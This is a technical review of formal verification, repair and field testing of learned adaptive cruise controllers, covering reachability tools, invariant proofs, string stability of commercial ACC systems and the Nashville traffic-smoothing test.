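Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the car can reach from a given set of starting states. When a network controls the car, the tool repeats four operations for each control step:

1. It takes a set of states, such as a box with one range for the gap and one for the speed difference.
2. It calculates limits on the commands that the network can give anywhere in the box.
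3. It moves the whole box forward through the car's equations, allowing for every command within those limits.
4. It checks whether the new box, or any state on the way to it, includes a crash. If not, the new box becomes the start of the next step.

An example in the two-state model of gap and speed difference starts with a gap of 40 to 42 m and a closing speed of 10 to 11 m/s. If the network brakes at between 4 and 6 m/s² for every state in these ranges, then after 0.1 s the gap is between 38.9 and 41.0 m and the closing speed is between 9.4 and 10.6 m/s (own calculation).

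The new box contains every state the car can reach, but also some it can't. Its range of closing speeds has widened from 1 to 1.2 m/s, because the calculation combines the fastest approach with the weakest braking. If the network brakes harder when the car closes faster, as it should, the true range shrinks to 0.8 m/s. The excess builds up, and if the limits on the command stayed 2 m/s² apart, the box would span 11 m/s of closing speed after 5 s (own calculation). Once the box includes a gap of zero, the tool reports "unknown", because the crash could be real or could come from the approximation.

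Better tools keep more information about how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state and carries these through the car's equations. Tools can also divide the starting set into smaller pieces. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces for a problem about a small drone and took almost an hour to complete the proof.

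The check between control steps also matters, because a tool that examined only the ends of each step could miss a crash. Suppose the gap is 10 cm, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the car brakes at the model's limit of 100 m/s². At the end of a 0.1 s step, the gap is 10 cm again and the cars are moving apart. But halfway through the step, the calculated gap is −2.5 cm, which means the cars have collided (own calculation).

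### The ARCH-COMP problem

The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition used this specification:

- The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 m, travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. It brakes on a constant command of −2 m/s².
- The ego car starts between 10 and 11 m, travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s.
- Neither car is accelerating at the start.
- For the next 5 s, the distance between the cars must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's speed.

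All four competing tools proved that the supplied network meets it:

| Tool | Time for the proof |
|---|---|
| CORA | 3.2 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 0.5 s |
| immrax | 0.1 s |

The fastest result, from immrax, is for a slightly different system in which the network updates its command continuously instead of every 0.1 s. This difference can reverse a result. On a pendulum-balancing problem, the other three tools proved that the controller works, while immrax found a violation.

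The ACC problem is easy by the competition's standards. JuliaReach needed 14 minutes for a double pendulum, and no tool could verify the full spacecraft docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer vehicle models and harder specifications for future rounds.

#### A car that ignores the lead car also passes

The specification is also easy for the controller, since a car that simply holds its speed meets it. The worst start has the smallest distance, the slowest lead car and the fastest ego car. The result follows in five steps (own calculation):

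1. The lead car starts at 90 m and the ego car at 11 m, so the distance is 79 m.
2. With its lag of 0.5 s, the lead car's acceleration after t seconds is −2 × (1 − e^(−2t)). Adding this up over 5 s reduces its speed from 32 to about 23 m/s.
3. The lead car covers about 139 m in that time, including a small loss to air drag.
4. The ego car covers 5 × 30.2 = 151 m, so the final distance is 79 + 139 − 151 = 67 m.
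5. The required distance is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52 m.

The distance grows slightly at first, because the lead car starts out faster, then shrinks to its minimum at the end. The inattentive car therefore passes with about 15 m to spare. It would still pass if it accelerated towards the braking lead car on a constant command of just under 0.9 m/s².

The short time limit is the main reason. If the lead car kept braking, the car at constant speed would get closer than the required distance after about 6.6 s and crash after just over 10 s (own calculation). If the problem were extended to 7 s, the network would have to react. The current version is adequate for comparing verification tools but is weak evidence about car following.

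### From five seconds to all time

A proof that covers 5 s can't be repeated to cover a longer trip. It assumes the lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s, but after 5 s the lead car has slowed to 23 m/s.

A proof for all time needs an invariant, which is a set of states that the car never leaves. The proof has to establish three facts:

- Every starting state is in the set.
- No state in the set is a crash.
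- From every state in the set, the network's command keeps the car in the set until the next command, without a crash in between.

The last fact applies again at each new step, so the car stays safe however long it drives.

Teuber and colleagues use the recoverable states, in which the gap is positive and at least c² / 200 for a closing speed of c. They first proved in KeYmaera X that a car stays in these states if it obeys rules similar to those in Fulton and Platzer's shield. The rules always allow full braking, and they allow any other command only if it causes no crash before the next check and leaves a long enough gap for full braking at that point.

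Teuber and colleagues check in advance that the network's commands satisfy the conditions of the KeYmaera X proof in every state of the invariant, whereas a shield would check each command while the car drives. They need to examine only one command at a time because the proof already covers the car's motion.

At a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, full braking needs 3.1 m, so the state is in the set. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 s, the gap falls to 2.5 m and a crash becomes unavoidable. The network must brake at more than about 21.6 m/s² to stay in the set (own calculation). Teuber and colleagues found that one of their networks gave unsafe commands in a region that includes this state.

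#### Checking the network against a curved boundary

The rules contain squared speeds, but most tools for verifying networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore divide the state space into pieces and enclose each curve between straight lines. They pass the resulting linear problems to an existing tool, nnenum, then check each apparent failure against the exact curve. For their larger network, this check discarded 1,889 apparent failure regions that came only from the approximation.

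The tested networks had two or four layers of 64 units each. The analysis took between 47 and 300 s, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network gave unsafe commands for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and simulations confirmed that these commands could cause crashes.

A controller that is unsafe on a small share of inputs can crash in a much larger share of runs, because a car passes through many states on each run and a single bad command is enough to cause a crash. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, the reference network from Teuber and colleagues crashed in 12.7 per cent of 1,000 runs. The share of unsafe inputs and the share of runs that crash are based on different ways of choosing states, so their ratio has no exact meaning.

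Teuber and colleagues retrained the larger network twice, with extra starts in the unsafe regions. The final version was safe for all time except in a tiny region with gaps below 8 cm and closing speeds up to 2 m/s. They suggest an emergency-braking backup for these states. The proof also does not cover a car that falls more than 100 m behind.

#### Comparison with time-limited tools

Teuber and colleagues also tried four reachability tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition on their larger network, using only 0.009 per cent of the states that their own method covered. NNV took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s, a single control step, and the other three tools reached no conclusion. Their own method took 124 s to prove safety for unlimited time over the whole range, except for the small region left for the backup.

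The comparison favours the new method because someone had already worked out the invariant, whereas the reachability tools had to calculate the car's motion themselves. Newer versions of those tools may do better. Faster software would not solve another problem, which appeared when Teuber and colleagues tried to make NNV prove that the car never leaves the invariant. Because NNV could not handle the curved boundary, they replaced it with straight lines and left out the states closest to the edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then verified the retrained network for gaps of 2 to 3 m, but it also verified the original network, which was known to be unsafe.

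Leaving out the states near the edge makes the proof easier, but it removes the cases that matter most, because a slightly weak command in those states causes a crash.

General-purpose logic solvers did no better. Teuber and colleagues gave six of them the complete network and the exact conditions, and after up to 12 hours each had run out of time or memory or returned "unknown".

### Repairing an unsafe controller

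*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses a different method for its all-time proof, one that does not require an invariant in advance. Its controllers give one command per cell, so the tool can determine the exact command for any box inside a single cell. After each step, it cuts the new boxes along the cell boundaries and merges those that fall in the same cell.

The tool also compares each new set of states with the previous one. If the new set lies inside the old one, further steps can't add states, and the old set is an invariant. This happened within 200 steps, or 20 s of simulated driving, for every repaired cruise controller.

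#### How the repair works

The five cruise controllers were unsafe after training, so verification failed at first. Blocking the last command before each crash would not have been enough, because the decisive mistake often comes several steps earlier. The repair method, called ReachECO, therefore works backwards:

1. It runs the reachability analysis until a command leads to a crash or to a state already in the losing set.
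2. It tries other commands for that cell and looks for one with a safe continuation.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches for an earlier correction, looking one step further ahead.
4. When it has found corrections for all the failures, it chooses one command for each cell that satisfies all of them, and stays as close as it can to the original controller.
5. It restarts the analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

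During the search, the tool adds states with no safe command to its estimate of the losing set so that it doesn't examine them again. The researchers prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly with the result "unknown", and that any controller it returns is safe in the model.

Knowing the losing set saves a great deal of work. For starting gaps up to 30 m, verification and repair took the following times on average:

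| Information available | Time |
|---|---|
| Crash states only, without learning the losing set | 163 s |
| Crash states only, learning the losing set during the search | 29 s |
| Part of the losing set, calculated beforehand | 11 s |
| Complete losing set | 3 s |

For gaps up to 100 m, repair took about 2 s with the complete losing set and 19 s without it. The 19 s repair relied on a different hint, which was to consider only full braking as a correction. Searching over 11 possible commands was not feasible at this size because the tool would have had to look at least 11 steps ahead. Full braking is the obvious correction for a car following another in one lane, but an engineer might not know which correction to suggest for a vehicle that can also steer.

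#### Repair compared with retraining

The researchers compared ReachECO with several other methods on the 100 m problem:

| Method | Losing set given? | Certified safe? | Time | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining a conventional network on its failures | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
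| Adding a patch to a conventional network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, correcting only with full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with a distance reward | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

The last method, retraining with a reward for distance alone, produced controllers that still crashed in tests. In some runs, performance on the original reward also fell substantially.

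Retraining can therefore produce a provably safe controller. In the two successful versions, a verifier located the failures and the training data labeled each one with full braking as the correct response. The unsuccessful version also started some runs in dangerous states, but it had no verifier to locate its failures and learned its responses by trial and error. The experiment doesn't show whether the verifier or the labeled responses mattered more.

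ReachECO's main advantage over the successful retraining methods is that it leaves most of the controller unchanged. Retraining the same kind of controller changed its command almost everywhere, even though the training data included 100,000 safe examples of the original behaviour. The patch for a conventional network changed even less than ReachECO did, but that network was safer to begin with, and the verifier could not process the patched version.

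A proof can fail even when the controller is safe. In a separate task, a simulated car steering around obstacles completed 1,000 test runs without a violation, but verification failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, after which the proof succeeded. The test runs had almost never visited some of these cells. The changes may have removed a rare danger or only compensated for the tool's approximations.

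### What the higher reward says about the cost of safety

The repair raised the average reward of the five cruise controllers from 2,434 to 3,861, which suggests that safety did not require a large sacrifice in performance.

Most of the increase comes from avoiding the crash penalty. A rough calculation can separate this effect from any change in ordinary driving. Assume that every run with a crash scores −2,000, the size of the penalty, because the car earns little before it crashes. The average for the other runs then follows from the published crash rates and rewards (own calculation):

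| Crash rate before repair | Estimated reward before repair, runs without a crash | Reward after repair, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2% | 3,900 | 3,895 |
| 22.1% | 3,780 | 3,754 |
| 25.6% | 3,970 | 3,943 |
| 29.8% | 3,830 | 3,798 |
| 33.4% | 3,940 | 3,916 |

The repaired controllers' average reward is within 1 per cent of what the original controllers earned in runs without a crash. Even this difference may overstate the loss from repair, because the repaired controllers' averages include the starts that used to end in a crash. Those starts require harder braking, which earns less reward under any safe controller.

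The published standard deviations of the rewards support the assumption. If the controller that crashed in 25.6 per cent of runs always scored either −2,000 or 3,970, its standard deviation would be about 2,600 (own calculation), and the paper reports 2,589. After repair, the standard deviations of all five controllers were below 50.

In this benchmark, making the controller safe barely reduced its reward. This result depends on a reward that hardly conflicts with safety. The reward favours gentle commands but sets no target headway, so a longer gap isn't penalised until it exceeds 200 m. The model's extremely strong brakes also make emergencies very short. If braking were limited to 3 m/s² and the reward favoured following at 1 s, a controller that left enough room for the lead car to brake fully would lose spacing reward at every step.

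### How reliable the verification software is

These proofs are only as reliable as the programs that produce them. KeYmaera X checks the logical part of Teuber's proof, but the part about the network depends on nnenum. A bug in a tool like nnenum could make an unsafe network appear safe.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a competition that tests verification tools on networks in isolation, without a vehicle model in a loop. This is the kind of problem that remains once an invariant is known. One benchmark, cersyve, combines the equations of motion, the controller and a learned safety condition into a single network for each of nine control tasks. The tools must then prove that the system cannot leave its safe set.

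Verification tools can handle much larger networks when they analyze the network without the system it controls. The largest network in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters, whereas the ARCH-COMP networks have at most about a thousand units. In ARCH-COMP, the tool has to pass its sets of reachable states through the network again at every control step, and the approximation errors accumulate.

The winning VNN-COMP tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track and had one incorrect result. The version of nnenum in the competition solved 1,378 and had 58 incorrect results. Not all of these incorrect results are false claims of safety, because they include cases in which a tool reported a failure but supplied no valid example of it. They come from many kinds of network and do not show an error in the cruise-control proof, but they are a good reason to check an important proof with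 a second tool. For the ARCH-COMP problem, three tools with different methods reached the same conclusion about the same system.

Anyone can check a claim that a network is unsafe by running the network on the failing input, but there is no such simple test for a claim that it is safe. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. For now, the competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one.

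Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. An output very close to a safety limit can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network. ReachECO addresses this by allowing for rounding in its calculations or by checking that no rounding occurs.

### What the proofs assume

A correct proof applies to only one exact network. Any later training changes the network, so it requires a new check. Teuber and colleagues reuse the logical proof after retraining and repeat only the network analysis, which takes a few minutes.

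A proof also covers only the starting states it assumes. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* certified one spacecraft-docking controller without changing it, but the same controller broke the speed limit in 4.4 per cent of test runs that started from a wider circle around the docking point. These failures don't contradict the proof, which covers only a smaller starting region where the tests found no violations.

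The cruise control proofs that cover unlimited time assume that the lead car holds a constant speed, so any positive gap counts as safe when both cars travel at the same speed. But two cars travelling at 30 m/s with a 20 m gap would collide at a closing speed of about 40 km/h if the lead car braked at 8 m/s² and the ego car responded 0.1 s later by braking at 5 m/s² (own calculation). The ARCH-COMP proof covers a braking lead car, but only one that follows a single fixed command for 5 s.

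All these proofs also assume exact measurements. In the earlier state, with a closing speed of 25 m/s and a measured gap of 5 m, the network must brake at more than 21.6 m/s². If the true gap is 4.5 m, it must brake at more than about 40 m/s². A network that brakes at 30 m/s² would pass the check for the measured gap, but after one step on the road no amount of braking could prevent the crash (own calculation).

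A reachability tool can allow for such errors by giving the network a larger box than the one that contains the car's true state. With errors of up to 0.5 m, a true gap of 40 to 42 m becomes an input of 39.5 to 42.5 m. The bounds on the command then widen, the reachable sets grow faster and the proof becomes harder to complete.

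## From one simulated follower to lines of cars and public roads

On a busy road, the ego car is also the lead car for the driver behind. If it slows slightly more than the car ahead did, the next driver must respond to a larger change, and the change can keep growing along the line. A policy can therefore keep its own car from colliding and still cause hard braking several cars back.

A line of cars is string stable if speed disturbances shrink as they pass back along it. String-unstable lines can produce phantom traffic jams, which have no visible cause. The amplification ratio is the size of a speed change in one car divided by its size in the car ahead. If a lead car slows by 2 m/s and the ratio is 1.1, the first follower slows by 2.2 m/s, the tenth by 5.2 m/s and the twentieth by 13.5 m/s. With a ratio of 0.9, the tenth follower slows by only 0.7 m/s (own calculation).

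### How a small overreaction arises

The standard gap-holding formula sets the acceleration to k₁ times the spacing error plus k₂ times the speed difference. If the lead car's speed rises and falls regularly, the amplification ratio R depends on the frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period in seconds. With a target headway h and no delay:

- R² = (k₁² + k₂² × ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (h × k₁ + k₂)² × ω²)

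R stays at or below 1 at every frequency if:

- h² × k₁ + 2 × h × k₂ ≥ 2

Theodosis and colleagues give this as the exact condition for one common definition of string stability, which compares the total squared disturbance in successive cars. They also show that gains satisfying their safety condition, h × k₂ ≥ 1, always satisfy the string-stability condition. But a string-stable controller can still lack their safety guarantee.

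With k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.5 and a headway of 1 s, the left side of the condition is 1.2, and a wave with a period of about 24 s grows by 6 per cent per car. Increasing the headway to 1.53 s raises the left side to 2 and stops the growth. If k₂ is halved at this headway to make the response gentler, waves grow again, by up to 7 per cent per car (own calculation).

Following the headway target exactly would damp waves. To keep that headway, the car must accelerate at w / h, where w is the speed difference from the lead car and h is the headway, so its speed is a smoothed version of the lead car's. With a 1.5 s headway and a 20 s wave, R is about 0.90 (own calculation). A car that keeps a constant distance must match the lead car's speed exactly, so R is 1 even with a perfect response.

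Amplification starts when a car slows too late or too little. The gap becomes too short, and the car must then drive more slowly than the lead car to reopen it. A jerk penalty can encourage this kind of response. *Adaptive Cruise Control Utilizing Noisy Multi-Leader Measurements* (Ni, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1978 analysis by Steven Shladover which found that limiting jerk can destabilise the cars behind. Gentle driving requires a longer headway.

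A test with one follower barely shows the problem. If the ego car drives 0.2 m/s too slowly for 5 s, its spacing changes by 1 m. The cost function of Lin and colleagues penalises that change only a fifth as much as an acceleration command of 1 m/s². The policy can score well because the episode has no cars behind the follower.

### Commercial cruise control amplifies disturbances

For *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. With its ACC on, each car followed a lead car through planned speed changes. The researchers then fitted the gap-holding formula, with an added sensing delay, to the recordings.

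All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest headway settings. The left side of the stability condition, which should be at least 2, ranges from 0.30 to 0.90 across the 14 fits, even without counting the delay (own calculation). The results for the full-size sedan show how the settings differ:

| | Shortest setting | Longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 0.82 s | 2.05 s |
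| Gain on spacing error, k₁ | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Gain on speed difference, k₂ | 0.338 | 0.167 |
| Delay | 0.95 s | 0.99 s |
| Left side of the stability condition (own calculation) | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Fastest growth per car, including delay (own calculation) | 28% | 16% |

The longer headway slows the growth but does not stop it, partly because the car responds more weakly at that setting. If the car combined the longest headway with the gains of the shortest setting, the left side would be 1.6. Without the delay, the fastest growth at the shortest setting would be 13 per cent instead of 28 (own calculation).

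Gunter and colleagues checked the result with seven of these sedans in a line, all at the shortest setting, behind an automated lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its ACC switched off and the driver took over. The dip grew from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23 per cent per car (own calculation). The fitted model predicted a smaller dip, so it may understate the instability of the real cars.

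The car models differed widely in simulated lines. With a mid-size SUV at its shortest setting, in lines of more than four cars, either a gap closed completely or a car became too slow for its ACC. Neither happened with a hybrid hatchback in lines of up to 15. A zero gap in these simulations does not mean that real cars would collide, because the simulation leaves out emergency braking. Gunter and colleagues also note that human drivers might amplify disturbances even more, but they did not test this.

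Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, found that a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable but that moderately long lines of it could still damp some disturbances. This can happen because amplification depends on the period of the disturbance. Under the amplification formula, for the sedan at its shortest setting, waves with periods below about 19 s shrink while slower ones grow (own calculation). A short test with quick changes of speed could therefore make an unstable controller look stable.

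### Learned cars in simulated traffic

Ni and colleagues trained cruise controllers with PPO and tested them in a line of 20 cars. The policy has a memory layer, which lets it use a sequence of noisy measurements instead of only the latest one. The reward penalises time-gap errors three times as heavily as jerk, and adds a further penalty whenever the time-gap error grows.

One version follows only the car directly ahead, with a target time gap of 1 s. The other adds a second controller that aims to stay 2 s behind the car two places ahead, which radar can sometimes detect because the signal passes under the vehicle in between. The system uses the lower of the two commanded accelerations, so the second controller can make it brake earlier but can never cancel braking for the car directly ahead.

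In the test, the first car slowed from 33 to 21 m/s at 3 m/s², held that speed for 5 s and accelerated again. The followers had a 0.2 s sensor delay that was absent from training. With one car in view, the followers reduced the 12 m/s dip slightly, although the reward does not account for the cars behind. With two cars in view and little noise, the dip shrank to about 9.3 m/s by the last follower, a reduction of about 1.3 per cent per car (own calculation).

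The benefit faded as measurements of the second car became less accurate. When the random errors reached a standard deviation of 2 m and 2 m/s, the two-car version performed about as well as the one-car version. At the three lower noise levels, the two-car version was also more comfortable, with over 90 per cent of its jerk values in the range the researchers class as comfortable.

These results show that a learned controller with a short headway can damp a disturbance, at least in a line of identical cars. The experiments did not include missed detections or false alarms, which could matter more than random errors. Falsely detecting a slow car two places ahead could cause needless braking, because the system always follows the more cautious controller. The experiments also left out emergencies that require braking harder than the policy's limit of 6 m/s².

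#### Mixing learned and human drivers

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* varies the share of cars in simulated traffic that are driven by a learned policy. The Intelligent Driver Model controls the rest, and every car with a learned policy has a target time gap of 1.5 s. The researchers simulate a line of 100 cars one at a time, with each car following the recorded motion of the one ahead.

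| Share of learned cars | Road capacity (vehicles per hour) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | |
| 25% | 1,609 | 0.82% |
| 50% | 1,614 | 1.13% |
| 75% | 1,632 | 2.25% |
| 100% | 1,716 | 7.52% |

About 70 per cent of the gain appears only when learned cars replace the last quarter of the human-driver models (own calculation). The researchers attribute the small early gains to the continued influence of human driving. The figures come from one simulated lead-car trajectory, so the difference of five vehicles per hour between shares of 25 and 50 per cent may mean little.

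Capacity is also different from string stability. The study measures flow in short sections of the simulation where cars travel at nearly steady speeds. This is a sensible way to estimate capacity, but it excludes the growing and shrinking waves that would show whether the line is stable. Comparing the speed dips of successive cars in the same simulated trajectories could test for stability.

#### Learned headway advice near a merge

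A learned controller can also improve traffic without driving any car. In *Cooperative Cruising*, Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to send headway settings to ACC cars approaching a motorway merge. Longer headways make room for merging cars and so reduce sudden braking.

The controller receives the average speed and traffic density in 21 road segments. Every 2.5 s it chooses a headway between 1.5 and 6 s for each of the two segments before the merge. The researchers considered speed limits as an alternative, but found that a constant limit lowers downstream density only temporarily, while a longer headway keeps it low for as long as the setting applies.

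They tested the idea on a simulated 2 km stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee at maximum traffic inflow, with 30 runs for each setting. When every car followed the advice, average speed rose by up to 13 per cent on a single-lane road and 7 per cent on a four-lane road. On the four-lane road, the learned advice beat a fixed headway at every share of ACC cars tested, from 20 to 100 per cent.

A controller could raise the average speed on the simulated road by keeping cars from entering it, so Veksler and colleagues count cars waiting to enter as travelling at zero speed.

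They leave collision avoidance to each car's ACC, and the recommended headway is never below the default of 1.5 s. No crashes occurred, but the ACC was simulated using the Intelligent Driver Model with an adjustable headway, rather than a model fitted to a commercial system. The researchers recommend calibrating it with real data before road use. Measurements by Gunter and colleagues suggest why, since they show that real ACC systems can amplify disturbances even at long headways. Drivers would also have to accept the recommended headways, and 6 s at the 70 mph limit is a gap of about 188 m (own calculation).

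### The Nashville field test

Experiments with one controlled car came before any large test on a public road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers used an explicit formula to control the speed of one of 22 cars on a circular track, damping the waves that the other drivers had produced. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that the controller reduced the variance of speed by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

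The CIRCLES research consortium tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022 with 100 partly automated cars. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team trained more than 150 drivers and that Nissan, General Motors and Toyota took part.

#### What the policy controlled

The learned policy in the Nashville cars adjusted the set speed and following gap of each car's own ACC, while the manufacturer's system still controlled acceleration and braking. The final controller combined two learned policies, one for low speeds and one for high speeds.

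A separate planner on a central server supplied target speeds based on traffic data that were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes in segments of 500 to 800 m. A car at 100 km/h covers 5 km in three minutes (own calculation), so the planner could miss a new queue close ahead. The cars exchanged no data with each other.

Jang and colleagues trained the policies with PPO in a one-lane simulator. A lead car replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24. One learned car followed it, with a group of simulated human drivers behind. They chose the human-driver settings so that stop-and-go waves would grow and the learned car would have waves to damp. They also modeled lane changes to check how the controllers handled cars entering and leaving the gap.

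The team had first developed a policy that commanded acceleration directly, between −3 and 1.5 m/s², but did not use it in the 100-car test. Its reward shows how to include the cars behind in the objective. It penalises:

- the average fuel use of the learned car and the human-driven cars behind it
- the square of the learned car's acceleration
- commands that a separate safety or gap-closing rule has to override
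- long time gaps

Without the override rules or a penalty on long gaps, the car could minimise fuel use by stopping. The penalty for overrides discourages the policy from relying on its safety layer, a problem the action governor's training did not solve.

#### The safety rules

The acceleration policy has a simple safety layer that brakes at 3 m/s² when a modified time to collision falls below 6 s. The modification lets the layer respond to tailgating by raising the ego car's speed by 4/30 and then adding 1 m/s before calculating the closing speed. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the calculated closing speed is 5 m/s instead of zero, so the car brakes whenever the gap is below 30 m.

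The rule still can't guarantee safety if the lead car brakes fully, because a 30 m gap at this speed is far too short for a car that can brake at only 3 m/s². Jang and colleagues use the rule mainly to improve training and note that the real cars have many other safeguards. In the Nashville test, the car's own ACC handled the spacing, so the learned policy never had to decide whether to brake in an emergency.

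#### Results in simulation and on the road

Before the test, Jang and colleagues compared candidate controllers in simulations where 4 per cent of the cars were automated. The table compares traffic under the deployed combination with traffic without automated cars. The ranges cover two versions of the speed planner, and I calculated the percentages.

| Traffic | Distance per unit of fuel | Vehicles per hour | Average speed |
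|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +3% | +15% | +9% |
| Stop-and-go wave | +21 to +30% | +2 to +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | about 0% | +1 to +2% | about 0% |

The fuel savings therefore came mostly from damping waves. Used alone, the low-speed policy also saved a lot of fuel in free-flowing traffic, but it did so by cutting average speed by more than a quarter. The deployed controller avoided this slowdown, since its free-flow results exactly matched those of the high-speed policy. A designer who looked only at fuel use would have preferred the low-speed policy everywhere.

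In a separate simulation of 200 cars, the acceleration policy controlled one car in twenty and improved overall fuel efficiency by 12.67 per cent. It kept longer gaps than the human-driver model, which gave it room to slow gradually. The cars it controlled kept moving when the first car stopped. Smooth driving is useful when the gap is long, but with a short gap it tends to amplify traffic waves.

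The Nashville test had an unusually good measuring system. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the motorway, with software that tracks individual vehicles, so researchers can study the surrounding drivers as well as the test cars. The cameras don't measure fuel use, so any estimate of fuel savings for the whole road depends on an energy model.

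Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, used this system to study a single test car in one of the four lanes. They report that the car reduced speed oscillations and differences in speed between vehicles. This is direct evidence that one car can smooth real traffic, but the car used an explicit feedback formula, so the result is not evidence of how well the learned policy worked.

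Measuring the effect of the whole learned fleet is harder than comparing two simulations, because the same traffic never occurs twice, and weather, demand or a minor incident can change traffic waves more than a few automated cars do. An earlier road test of four cars under learned control faced the same problem. Its reported energy saving of about 11 per cent came from simulation, although the researchers also replayed the cars' recorded speeds and found that simulation and road behaviour agreed well.

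Han and Feng use a similar task to train policies for vehicles and roads that vary. Their learned car drives third in line and is rewarded for damping oscillations, while its mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip change. This would test the assumption, made in most simulations of lines of cars, that every learned car responds in the same way.

### Separating the policy from the car and driver

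Road data about ordinary ACC cars cannot show whether a learned policy is safe. Gunter and colleagues treated each system as a black box, and their fitted formula does not show how the manufacturer wrote or tuned the code. None of their test results depends on the system containing a trained network.

Crash and insurance statistics would be even harder to interpret, because they reflect the combined effect of the ACC system, the automatic emergency brake and the driver. Drivers also choose when to use ACC. If they use it mainly on motorways in good weather, a low crash rate per kilometre could be due to those conditions. A fair comparison would need similar cars on similar roads and a record of whether ACC was active just before each crash.

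The driver's choice of gap setting alone can change the risk considerably. At 30 m/s, the fitted model of the full-size sedan keeps a gap of about 33 m at its shortest setting and 68 m at its longest. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the sedan responds after its fitted delay, the sedan must brake at about 7.5 m/s² at the shortest setting and 4.8 m/s² at the longest. Both figures exceed the 3.5 m/s² that ISO allows ACC at high speed, so the driver or the emergency brake would have to help. The chosen speed also matters, since driving 10 per cent faster adds 21 per cent to the braking distance (own calculation).

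A driver's attention matters most when the system reaches a limit. In the seven-car test, the last car's ACC switched off when the disturbance was largest. Staff could warn the test drivers by radio before the lead car changed speed. An ordinary driver would have no warning and might have been relying on the system for an hour.

A policy that follows other cars perfectly would still be untested on much of driving. For example, a lane closed for roadworks may contain no lead car. A policy that receives only a gap and two speeds has no input for cones, a closed lane or a worker directing traffic, so it may treat the closure as open road and accelerate. A driverless car has to recognise the closure and choose another path, and changing its headway or jerk penalty would not enable it to do so.
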